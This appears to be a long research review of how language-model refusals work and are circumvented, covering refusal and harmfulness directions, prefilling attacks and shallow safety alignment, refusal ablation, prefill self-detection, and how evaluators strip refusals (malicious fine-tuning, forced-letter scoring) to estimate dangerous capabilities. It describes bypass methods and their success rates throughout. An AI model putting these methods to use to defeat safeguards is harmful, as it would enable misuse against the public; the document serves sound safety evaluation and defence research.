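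Two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.7 overlap a lot, since each has a component of √((1 + 0.7)/2) ≈ 0.92 along the line midway between them and only about 0.39 at right angles to it. But the two kinds of refusal aren't interchangeable. A classifier trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, while one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Son and colleagues suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds in later layers.

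### "Refuse" or "this is harmful"?

The difference in means can't separate harmfulness from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by examining harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

They compared activations at two positions. At the last token of the request, the mistakes grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer still had activations similar to those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers, the mistakes grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse, so the same request resembled those the model would accept.

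The difference in means at the earlier position gave a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two directions had different meanings. The researchers therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No".

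| Request | No edit | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

Changing the harmfulness direction reversed the model's verdict. Adding the refusal direction pushed the model towards "No" in both cases, even though "No" here meant the request was safe.

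A reader of the researchers' online post objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the vector may just trigger words that express refusal, and they left open whether models have a higher-level concept of declining.

The harmfulness direction comes from the last token of the request, so it may partly reflect how requests end, the problem that *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* raised. But punctuation alone would probably not reverse the answer to a question about harm, so the test is some evidence against this.

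### What depends on the answer

An evaluator can't assume that one edit will remove every refusal. If some remain, the evaluator may mistake them for a lack of knowledge.

An evaluator may want to keep some of the remaining refusals. When Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction from one model, refusals on safety and content grounds fell to between 0% and 15%, depending on the category. Refusals of requests that were vague, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities also fell, from 100% to between 34% and 45%. An edited model may therefore attempt questions that the original model would have correctly said it couldn't answer.

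Protecting one direction isn't enough for developers, because removing others can also bypass refusal. Piras and colleagues tested one model that had extra training designed to divert harmful activations. It gave harmful answers to 5% of requests when a single direction was removed, and to 26% when several were removed. *HARC* (2026) found that some jailbreak prompts suppress the refusal direction and others suppress the harmfulness direction. Its proposed defence trains the model to link the two.

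The separation also helps defenders, because a model may still represent a request as harmful when it no longer refuses it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal and tested it on jailbreaks that rely on persuasion. On one model, it classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for a dedicated safety classifier. The signal changed little when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests.

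Using that signal to restore refusals is harder than using it to detect harmful requests. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose refusals had been bypassed, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) used the harm signal to detect every harmful request with no false alarms. But when the researchers added the harm direction to the activations, the best settings restored 71% to 83% of the refusals and also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless requests. The detector protects a downloaded model only if the user chooses to run it, as with any filter.

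## Why does writing the start of a model's answer get past its refusal?

Prefilling works because whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few words of its answer. When someone else writes those words so that they agree to the request, the model continues from there.

### The definition, with invented numbers

Call the request x and the tokens of the answer y₁, y₂ and so on. In an ordinary run, the model draws each token from

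P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

which gives the probability of every possible next token, given the request and the answer so far. The first token comes from P(· | x), where the model has only the request to go on. With prefilling, someone fixes the first k tokens as a prefix ŷ. In the definition that Struppek and colleagues use, the first token the model generates itself is then

yₖ₊₁ ~ P(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

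To see what difference this makes, split the probability of a compliant answer into two factors:

P(complies | x) = P(compliant opening | x) × P(carries on | x, compliant opening)

Prefilling sets the first factor to 1 and leaves the second alone.

Suppose a model refuses at the first token 97% of the time. On the rare occasions when it starts to comply, it turns back 10% of the time. In ordinary runs it complies 0.03 × 0.90 = 2.7% of the time, and in prefilled runs 90% of the time. Now suppose the developer trains it further, in one of two ways:

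| Model | Refuses at first token | Turns back after a compliant opening | Complies, ordinary run | Complies, prefilled run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 10% | 2.7% | 90% |
| Trained to refuse sooner | 99.9% | 10% | 0.09% | 90% |
| Trained to turn back | 97% | 95% | 0.15% | 5% |

On an ordinary safety test, both retrained models look excellent and almost the same. Only the last one resists prefilling.

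The example assumes the model might have written the supplied opening itself. Real prefixes vary in length and content, so the second factor differs for each.

Some models comply with many harmful requests even without prefilling. To isolate the effect of prefilling, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) subtracts the compliance rate without it from the rate with it, P(complies | x, ŷ) − P(complies | x). The difference is 87.3 percentage points for the original model above.

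### Training that changes the opening

If safety training made compliance unlikely at every point in an answer, a model would rarely continue a compliant opening, and prefilling would achieve little. Qi and colleagues argue that current training mostly lowers the chance that the model starts to comply, which they call shallow safety alignment. Their paper won one of three Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

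Some of their evidence comes from base models, two of which gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of a set of 330 harmful requests. The researchers then prefilled the answers with the opening of a refusal. The most effective opening lowered the rates to 2.1% and 1.0%, and the least effective lowered them to 16.4% and 14.1%. The models had learned in pretraining that text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to help. A developer could therefore make a model look safe by training it only to produce the first few words of a refusal.

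To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared two chat models with the base models behind them. They had a jailbroken model write harmful answers to the 330 requests, fed those answers to both versions of each model, and recorded what each version predicted at every position. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ P_chat(v) × ln[P_chat(v) / P_base(v)]

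The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. D is zero when the two versions make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more.

For simplicity, suppose a model can only decline or help, and that at the first token the chat model declines with probability 0.97 and the base model with probability 0.30. The KL divergence between them is then D = 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.30) + 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.70) ≈ 1.04. If, twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the chat model switches to declining with probability 0.10 and the base model with probability 0.08, then D ≈ 0.003, so safety training has barely changed the model's behavior at that point.

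In the real measurements, the divergence was also much higher over the first few tokens than later on, for both pairs of models.

To test this, the researchers gave an early chat model the first k tokens of a harmful answer and let it finish. Without these tokens, the model almost never gave a harmful answer.

| Tokens supplied | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |

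The first five tokens produced most of the increase in harmful answers, as the shallow account predicts. But the share of answers the judge found harmful levelled off at 57%. On the remaining requests, either the model turned back or what it wrote wasn't harmful enough to count. So "shallow" is a matter of degree, and in this model the second factor was well below 1.

Newer models have done worse on a similar test. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, so that they could test much longer prefixes. After a 25-token prefix, refusals on one benchmark fell from about 100% to below 10%. After 500 tokens, one model refused between 0% and 1.3% of requests on four benchmarks. A hosted model that the researchers regarded as having deeper safety training refused fewer than 25% after 100 tokens.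 The researchers detected refusals by searching the next 50 tokens for stock phrases, so they would have missed a model that refused later or continued with something harmless.

The standard explanation is still that safety training is shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current safety training as "known to be shallow" and builds on that. But this shallowness isn't inevitable. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a modified training procedure suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as the standard procedure did.

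### Why training stops early

Developers train on whole refusals, often hundreds of tokens long, so it is odd that the effect should be confined to the start.

Qi and colleagues attribute this weakness to the training data. People writing example answers for supervised fine-tuning would not naturally give half the instructions for a crime and then decline to continue. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap because it uses answers the model generates itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has almost no chance to penalise what would follow one.

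*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on how training adjusts the weights. The usual training loss for a target token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This loss pushes the token's score up with a strength of 1 − p, so the model learns very little from tokens it already gave a high probability. For example, if a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and, once the refusal is under way, gives a later word 0.98, the push is 0.95 for the first word and 0.02 for the later one, almost 50 times less. The model therefore learns mainly to start refusing, and it completes the refusal through its existing tendency to continue text.

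Lyu and colleagues call this habit autoregressive consistency. They prove that if the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, then at the start of safety training the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. Real models only partly fit this assumption. The researchers took 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability two base models gave each next token. It rose steeply over the first few tokens and then settled at around 0.5. With ε = 0.5 the bound is C, so the proof does not guarantee a smaller gradient. The evidence for autoregressive consistency in real models is therefore the measured rise in probability.

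The rise appeared in both the harmful answers and the refusals. The other half of the explanation is that the model's habit of completing a refusal after its first words also applies to harmful answers. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the same thing can happen at any point in an answer, so extending refusals a little deeper into the answer may not be enough.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a third explanation, which is that early tokens affect every later prediction, so the weights that shape them receive a training signal from many places at once. That would be true of any fine-tuning, not only safety training.

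These explanations are compatible, and nobody seems to have measured how much each contributes. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning also weakens safety training mainly in the first few tokens of an answer. When they fine-tuned a chat model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within a few updates, and its predictions changed most at those early tokens.

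### What the prefix does inside the model

A prefill doesn't change how the model represents the request, so if the model represented it as harmful before, it still does. In this kind of transformer, each position can draw only on the positions before it. The activations at the request therefore can't depend on anything in the answer, and *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* points out that they are bit-for-bit identical with and without a prefill.

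The same study tested why the harm signal no longer produces a refusal. It cut the attention from the first few generated tokens back to the prefix, so that the prefix could no longer affect them directly. This raised the refusal rate of a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters from 3% to 24%. When the study instead cut an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, the rate was 1%.

The result from the base version of that model is more informative, because that version has no safety training for a prefix to defeat. The same cut reduced its harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In a base model with seven billion parameters, the cut reduced harmful content from 68% to 30%. Most of the prefix's effect therefore seems to come from ordinary text continuation, and an attacker doesn't need to disable any special safety mechanism. However, the cut restored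 only a quarter of refusals in the chat model, so the prefix must also work in other ways.

Two smaller results from the study are consistent with this explanation. When the supplied opening was just as agreeable but announced something harmless, none of the answers contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% for the attack. The model continued with whatever the opening had announced, so agreement alone wasn't enough to produce a harmful answer. With a weakened prefix, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests, and the strength of the harm signal partly predicted which ones. It ranked a refused request above an answered one 63% to 72% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The harm signal and the supplied text seem to have opposing effects on whether the model refuses, and a strong enough prefix outweighs the signal.

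*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) measured, token by token, how strongly a model's activations favoured refusal words such as "sorry" and harm words such as "illegal". It used the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into the words it makes more likely. Both signals weakened over the course of the prefix. By the end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level typical of harmless requests, while the harm signal was still above its level for such requests. As the model continued writing, the refusal signal recovered more strongly in failed attacks than in successful ones.

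Some of that fading may only reflect the words in the prefix. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* similarly measured the harm direction at the start of the answer. The reading was 2.80 with no prefix and 0.22 with the attack, but an unrelated, harmless prefix lowered it further, to −0.82. Yang and colleagues partly allow for this by comparing each reading with readings from ordinary harmless answers. They also found that restoring the refusal signal brought refusals back, which is better evidence that losing the signal matters.

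Zhang and colleagues found that the activation at the latest generated token indicated harmfulness less reliably as an answer grew longer. But when they inserted the template's marker for a new assistant message partway through the answer and read the activation there, a simple classifier separated harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy.

### Fifty models and 115 prefixes

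Most of this evidence comes from a few small or older models. Struppek and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether prefilling works in practice, covering 50 models.

Their main test set, ClearHarm, contains 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request, they prepared five variants of each of 23 kinds of opening, which they call strategies. That makes 115 prefixes per request and 20,585 prefilled answers per model.

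Two judge models assessed every answer without seeing the prefix, so an agreeable opening couldn't sway them. One scored how much the answer would help someone cause harm, from 0 to 5, and the other gave a yes or no. The main results count an answer as harmful only if the first judge gave at least 4 and the second said yes. A strategy succeeded on a request if any of its five variants did. From this the researchers calculated two rates:

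- The best-strategy rate is the share of requests on which the model's single most successful strategy worked.
- The any-success rate is the share of requests on which at least one of the 23 strategies worked.

Making 115 attempts gives an attacker an advantage even without prefilling. The invented model from earlier complies in 2.7% of ordinary runs. If each run is independent, the chance that it complies at least once in 115 runs is 1 − 0.973¹¹⁵, or about 96%, and even five runs give about 13%. Struppek and colleagues therefore sent every request 115 times without a prefix and divided the answers into 23 groups of five. They then calculated the same two rates, again choosing the best group after seeing the results.

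How much prefilling adds depends on how often a model gives harmful answers without it. With no prefix, one large model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, and several older model families also had high rates. For those models, prefilling mostly saves an attacker time. Other models refused almost every request until they were prefilled.

The paper gives the most detail on six large recent models. For five of them, the best-strategy rate ran from 74% to over 90%, and the any-success rate was close to 100%. The sixth, a reasoning model, was more resistant, with a best-strategy rate of about a third and an any-success rate of 75%. Some other reasoning models also resisted general-purpose prefixes in certain settings, but prefixes tailored to a specific model worked better. None of the 50 models was fully robust. The researchers counted harmful material in a model's written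 reasoning as a successful attack even if the model refused in its final answer.

For comparison, they ran abliterated versions of three of the models five times per request, without any prefix. These versions gave harmful answers to 78%, 92% and 98% of the requests. Prefilling had roughly the same success rate when a request counted as a success if any attempt at it succeeded.

Larger models were not noticeably safer. Within most families, the any-success rate was about the same at every size, and in one family of reasoning models the larger versions were more vulnerable. Most of the rates were close to 100%, which left little room for differences between sizes to appear. Still, the results show that scale alone does not solve the problem.

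Most of the requests were for general information and needed little reasoning, so the results may not carry over to difficult technical questions. The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. Prefilling can also reduce a model's accuracy, by an amount that varies widely between models. Other studies have reported quite different success rates for prefilling.

### Do models recognise an opening that isn't theirs?

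A model that could tell that someone else had written its opening might disown the answer, or at least warn the user. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested this ability in ten open-weight models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 1,085 harmful requests, with and without a prefilled opening, then asked whether it had meant to give its answer or had done so by accident.

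Where the prefix had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had meant the answer 25.3% of the time on average. It is tempting to conclude that they recognised the other three-quarters as foreign. But a model that denies meaning anything it says would score perfectly on that measure. Nguyen and colleagues therefore rely on what they call the recognition gap:

Δ = P(claims the answer | no prefix) − P(claims the answer | prefix)

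The best model claimed about 87% of its ordinary answers as its own and 12.7% of its prefilled ones, a gap of 74.1 points. Models with three or four billion parameters had small or even negative gaps. One of them claimed only 5.5% of its harmful prefilled answers, which would look impressive without the comparison to its ordinary answers.

The result also depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the answer, three models from one family answered no almost every time, with or without a prefix, so their gap was zero. One of them had the 74-point gap on the first question.

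The larger models may often respond mainly to the harm in the answer and only slightly to who wrote it. The researchers tried a harmless prefix of the same length that was unrelated to the request. For two models, the gaps fell from 22 and 42 points with the harmful prefix to within a point of zero with the harmless one, even though someone else had written both prefixes. Two models from another family had gaps at least as large as with the harmful prefix, so they may have been responding to the mismatch itself.

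The models' explanations also suggest that refusal is involved. In 6,767 cases where a model disowned its answer, it mostly cited its policies, described a safety failure or said it hadn't intended to give that answer, and rarely mentioned a factual mistake or a misunderstanding. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from six of the larger models, every gap shrank to within six points of zero. Removing random directions also narrowed the gap in four of them, in one case by about as much. The refusal direction is part of the explanation, but some of the narrowing may come from editing the model at all.

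Training models to answer the first question correctly widened the gap in all six models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. The training didn't improve answers to the question about tampering, and it made most of the nine trained models more likely to comply with a harmful prefix, by up to 28.6 points. Nguyen and colleagues recommend screening outputs with a separate safeguard instead of relying on a model's reports about itself.

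Harmful requests make it hard to study whether a model notices inserted text, because the model might disown an answer simply for being harmful. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing trivial preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered consistently across seven rewordings, then inserted text arguing for the other option. They mostly tested models hosted by companies. When asked afterwards whether some of its text had been inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of insertions, depending on where the text was placed, and never reported an insertion when there was none. With more explicit prompting, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

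Detecting the inserted text and resisting it were largely separate, with a correlation of only 0.08 across models. A model might return to its usual preference without identifying the text as foreign, or identify it and go along with it anyway. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected detection, while a disagreement with the model's usual preference mainly affected resistance. Flaws in the testing also made some of the detection easier. In one test, the evaluation software had left hidden formatting tags in the messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as a clue.

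When Wang and colleagues replaced an earlier assistant message in a conversation and asked the model to continue, only two of the 14 models ever produced an unprompted comment about the replacement, and both did so rarely.

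## Why do safety evaluators switch refusals off?

When a model refuses a question, an evaluator learns that it is unwilling to answer, but not whether it could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in which OpenAI's gpt-oss models scored about 0% on long-form questions about biological threats because they refused every one. Human experts scored about 20%, and the larger model scored higher than that after OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology.

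A score of 0% would fairly describe what a cautious user gets from the released model, but it would be a very poor estimate of what someone could get by downloading the weights and removing the refusals.

### How to count a refused question

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions. The model refuses 40 and answers 60, 45 of them correctly. The evaluator then turns off the model's refusals and asks the 40 refused questions again, and the model gets 16 right.

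| Treatment of the 40 refused questions | Right answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| Leave them out | 45 of 60 | 75% |
| Remove the refusals and ask again | 61 of 100 | 61% |

The first score is too low because it counts every refusal as a wrong answer. The second is too high because it assumes the model would have got 30 of the 40 refused questions right, the same rate as on the questions it answered. That assumption is often doubtful, because a model tends to refuse the most specialised and dangerous questions, which may also be the hardest.

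More generally, suppose a model refuses a share ρ of the questions, gets a share a of the answered ones right and could get a share b of the refused ones right. Its capability on the test is then

(1 − ρ)a + ρb

In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.61. Counting refusals as wrong sets b to 0, and leaving them out sets b equal to a. An evaluator who doesn't bypass the refusals doesn't know b, so they can conclude only that the score is between 45% and 85%.

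The choice can also change which of two models looks more capable. A second model that never refuses and scores 55% would rank above the first model's raw score of 45%, but below the 61% the first model reaches without refusals.

The third score can also be misleading, because removing the refusals may change the model's accuracy. An evaluator can partly check for this by asking the modified model the 60 answered questions again.

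### Five methods, from cheap to expensive

Evaluators have several ways of dealing with refusals, and the more expensive ones generally come closer to what a determined attacker could achieve.

| Method | What the evaluator does | What the result can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding refusals | Recalculates the score without the refused questions | Whether the model knew those answers |
| Disabling filters | Turns off the separate checks on requests and answers | Whatever the model itself still refuses |
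| Prefilling | Writes the start of each answer | Answers in which the model turns back, and any accuracy lost |
| Refusal ablation | Removes the refusal direction | Refusals that survive the edit, and any accuracy lost |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model to comply, and sometimes to get better at the subject | What a more skilled or better-funded team could reach |

Discarding refusals works well when there are few of them, but it leaves no answers to score when a model refuses everything. Repeating a refused question is nearly as easy, but it works only if the model sometimes answers it.

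Disabling filters matters mainly for hosted models, and usually requires the developer's cooperation.

Of the methods in the table that act on the model's trained refusals, prefilling and ablation need the fewest resources. Prefilling doesn't change the weights, so the evaluator tests the same model that the developer released. Ablation is easier to use with an existing test because it doesn't change the text. It is particularly useful for long tasks in which the model writes many messages, since prefilling the first message may not affect the later ones.

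Refusal ablation and prefilling both give a lower bound on what a model can do. If an ablated model gets 61% of the questions right, and the grading is sound, anyone who repeats the edit can expect about the same accuracy. The model might be capable of more, because the edit may have left some refusals in place or reduced its accuracy. An attacker can also use other methods, such as training the model on new material or giving it a web browser.

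If the floor on a model's capability is above the level that a developer considers dangerous, the developer has its answer and doesn't need a more expensive test. A lower floor doesn't settle the question, because the model could still cross that level after further work.

Fine-tuning can raise the estimate of a model's capabilities, but it can also teach the model new material. Ablation is therefore a better way to find out what the original model knew, though the new material hardly matters for an estimate of what an attacker could do with the model.

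### Measuring the safety gap

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect of safeguards. They define a model's effective dangerous capabilities as its capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in these capabilities between the released model and the same model without its safeguards.

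The direct way to measure this would be to ask realistic dangerous questions and compare the answers with those of experts. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They therefore measured knowledge and willingness separately and multiplied them:

effective dangerous capabilities = accuracy × compliance rate

They measured accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. Its questions cover knowledge related to weapons and attacks but are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. To measure compliance, they generated 1,111 openly harmful questions in the same three fields and used a judge model to classify whether each response complied.

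Researchers tested five Llama-3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed the models' safeguards by ablation and by fine-tuning, in one case on only 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

On the biology questions, accuracy in the Llama-3 family rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. But the released models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, while models without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Accuracy multiplied by compliance stayed below 0.05 for most of the released models, whatever their size. Without safeguards it grew with size, so the gap between the released models and those without safeguards grew too. The Qwen-2.5 models showed the same pattern.

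Because accuracy hardly changes, the gap is roughly

accuracy × (compliance without safeguards − compliance with them)

Suppose compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model. The gap would be 0.55 × 0.90 ≈ 0.50 for the smallest and 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77 for the largest. The largest model's gap is bigger only because it knows more. An evaluator who tested only the released models would see almost none of this growth in knowledge.

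This multiplication can overstate a model's dangerous capabilities, though. The WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25% right by guessing. If it complied with 95% of requests, it would score 0.24 for dangerous capabilities it doesn't have. The formula also assumes that a model is as good at answering dangerous questions as harmless ones. That assumption would be badly wrong in the invented example, where the model got 75% of the answered questions right but only 40% of the refused ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too high if a model is worse at the dangerous questions.

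The finding about scale also covers only two model families, both with ordinary safety training. The researchers couldn't ablate the 405-billion-parameter model on their hardware, so the result for the largest size comes from fine-tuning alone. They didn't test prefilling.

### Forcing the model to pick a letter

Dombrowski and colleagues scored the WMDP questions by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D as its first token and counting the most probable letter as its answer. The model doesn't have to write an answer, so this works even if its most likely first word is the start of a refusal.

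*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, published in November 2026, found that the multiple-choice format can suppress refusals. The study made an open-ended version of each WMDP question by removing the answer options and rewording it where necessary. It tested both versions on two eight-billion-parameter models, and repeated every open-ended question eight or ten times because a model may refuse only some of the time.

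The models refused a substantial share of the open-ended questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones, even on questions they mostly refused in open-ended form. How often a model refused a question did not correlate significantly with whether it chose the right multiple-choice answer. So the models knew many of the answers they declined to give.

The researchers then looked for the part of the prompt responsible. They took questions that one model usually refused in open-ended form and showed it each question with four options but no instruction about how to answer. The probability that its reply would begin with a typical refusal word was about 0.5. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter lowered that probability to about 0.05. Telling the model that the question was multiple-choice, without restricting its reply to a letter, had much less effect. The other model behaved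 similarly. Restricting the reply to a letter therefore seems to matter more than offering a list of answers.

Measurements inside the models suggest how this happens. The study estimated which token each model was likely to output at successive layers. With open-ended questions, the refusal word became more likely gradually over many layers. With multiple-choice questions, the correct letter became likely within a few middle layers, and the refusal word never did. In one model, activations for usually refused questions were also much less aligned with the refusal direction in the multiple-choice version, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 for the open-ended version and 0.03 for harmless requests.

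To test the explanation, the researchers disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to choosing a letter. In one model, this raised the probability of a refusal word from less than 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. This supports the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the effect was small and didn't appear in the other model. The evidence for the explanation is therefore considerably weaker than the evidence for the behaviour itself.

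A forced-letter test is convenient for evaluators who want to measure knowledge, since it mostly avoids refusals without any change to the model. But the score is not evidence about safeguards, because a model that reliably refuses harmful requests could score the same as one that never refuses. A low score may only mean that the model knows little. The study recommends reporting open-ended results alongside multiple-choice ones.

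Picking the right option is also easier than producing the answer, and a multiple-choice score can miss damage to a model's writing. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards by fine-tuning, the models' scores on open-ended trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, although their multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed.

### Why OpenAI did more than remove refusals

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI wanted to know what a capable attacker could make it do. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that tests of an open-weight model should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it, including fine-tuning. OpenAI had to test the model before release because it couldn't recall the weights afterward.

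Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Their method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, had two parts. The first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% and could preserve its scores on general benchmarks. The second trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

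They included the second part because a sophisticated attacker might not stop at removing refusals. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it data on laboratory work, including protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

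In biology, the model improved substantially on many tests, and Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding a browser. An evaluator who only removed the refusals would have missed the browser's contribution. With only the browser added, the model would still have scored 0% on the one in-house biology test whose questions it always refused. The released model did not refuse many questions on the other three in-house tests, which used harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous ones.

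In cybersecurity, by contrast, there was nothing to gain from removing refusals, because the original model never refused the test challenges. The extra training raised the score on the professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time poorly, struggled with its tools or gave up too early on approaches that were working, problems that had little to do with computer security.

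OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, a hosted model it had already judged below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one in-house biology test and lower on the rest. The two performed about equally on external biology tests, and the fine-tuned model was no better than o3 in cybersecurity. An internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field, and the findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

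This is much closer to a worst case than an ablated model would have been, but it is still an estimate. Wallace and colleagues point out that their training data were limited and their tools basic. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, so an attacker might gain something by training the model on that material. On the other hand, they didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models in the comparison, so they probably understated what those models could do and made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

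### What developers and institutes did in 2026

In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their open-weight models for dangerous capabilities after removing the safeguards. Later reports discuss refusals more, though evaluators often count them instead of removing them.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares the company's 32-billion-parameter programming model with three other open-weight models. It lists their refusal rates on 13 tests of knowledge and experimental design, most of them multiple-choice. Meta's model refused 0.12% of the questions on one test and none on the others. The highest rate was 3.75%, for gpt-oss-120b.

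The same model had refused all of OpenAI's long-form biology questions. So a low refusal rate on a multiple-choice test shows that refusals can't have lowered the score by much, but not that a model is willing to help with something dangerous.

Meta also noticed "soft refusals" in the cybersecurity tests. gpt-oss-120b sometimes described a general strategy without carrying it out, rather than declining the challenge. This may have contributed to its 0% score on the hardest challenges. A search for phrases such as "I cannot" would miss this behaviour, and the evaluator would record a failure that looked like a lack of skill.

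Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, though it plans to explore the method in future. That assumption is questionable for removing refusals, because people already share thousands of abliterated models and a user needs only to download one. It is more reasonable for the kind of specialist training that OpenAI carried out.

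In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described the AI company's first open-weight model, which has 501 billion parameters. On World-Class Biology, a set of 96 difficult questions with free-form answers, Beam answered 37.9% correctly and refused 4.9%. Its accuracy on the questions it didn't refuse was 39.8%. Excluding refusals moved Beam from eighth to sixth among 13 models, but Reflection warns that this measure may compare models on different sets of questions.

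Publishing all three figures lets a reader work out how much the refusals could have affected the score. If Beam had correctly answered every question it refused, it would have scored 37.9 + 4.9 = 42.8%, still below the best model's 47.9%. On three other biology tests, Reflection counted any answer that didn't match the correct one as wrong and didn't report refusals separately, so a reader can't make the same calculation. For chemistry, it used the WMDP questions and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters.

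Beam refused openly dangerous questions much more often, declining 64.6% of high-risk biology requests on a separate test of refusals. These refusals make another of Reflection's results harder to interpret. In that trial, 20 people without a science background had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, half using Beam and half using another open-weight model, Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. Reflection doesn't report removing either model's refusals for the trial, so the low scores could be due to refusals as well as a lack of useful knowledge. With so few participants, the trial would have been weak evidence even if the refusals had been removed.

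The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested Kimi K3. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in July, a few days before the planned release of the weights. They disabled the system-level safeguards on the American hosted models they compared it with, to reduce refusals and measure the most those models could do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write exploits or attack simulated networks.

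Kimi K3 still did considerably worse than the strongest hosted models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while those models reached step 28.5. Outright refusals probably don't explain the difference, since Kimi K3 attempted the tasks. The institutes ran only some of their tests, and they don't report trying to improve Kimi K3's performance through fine-tuning.

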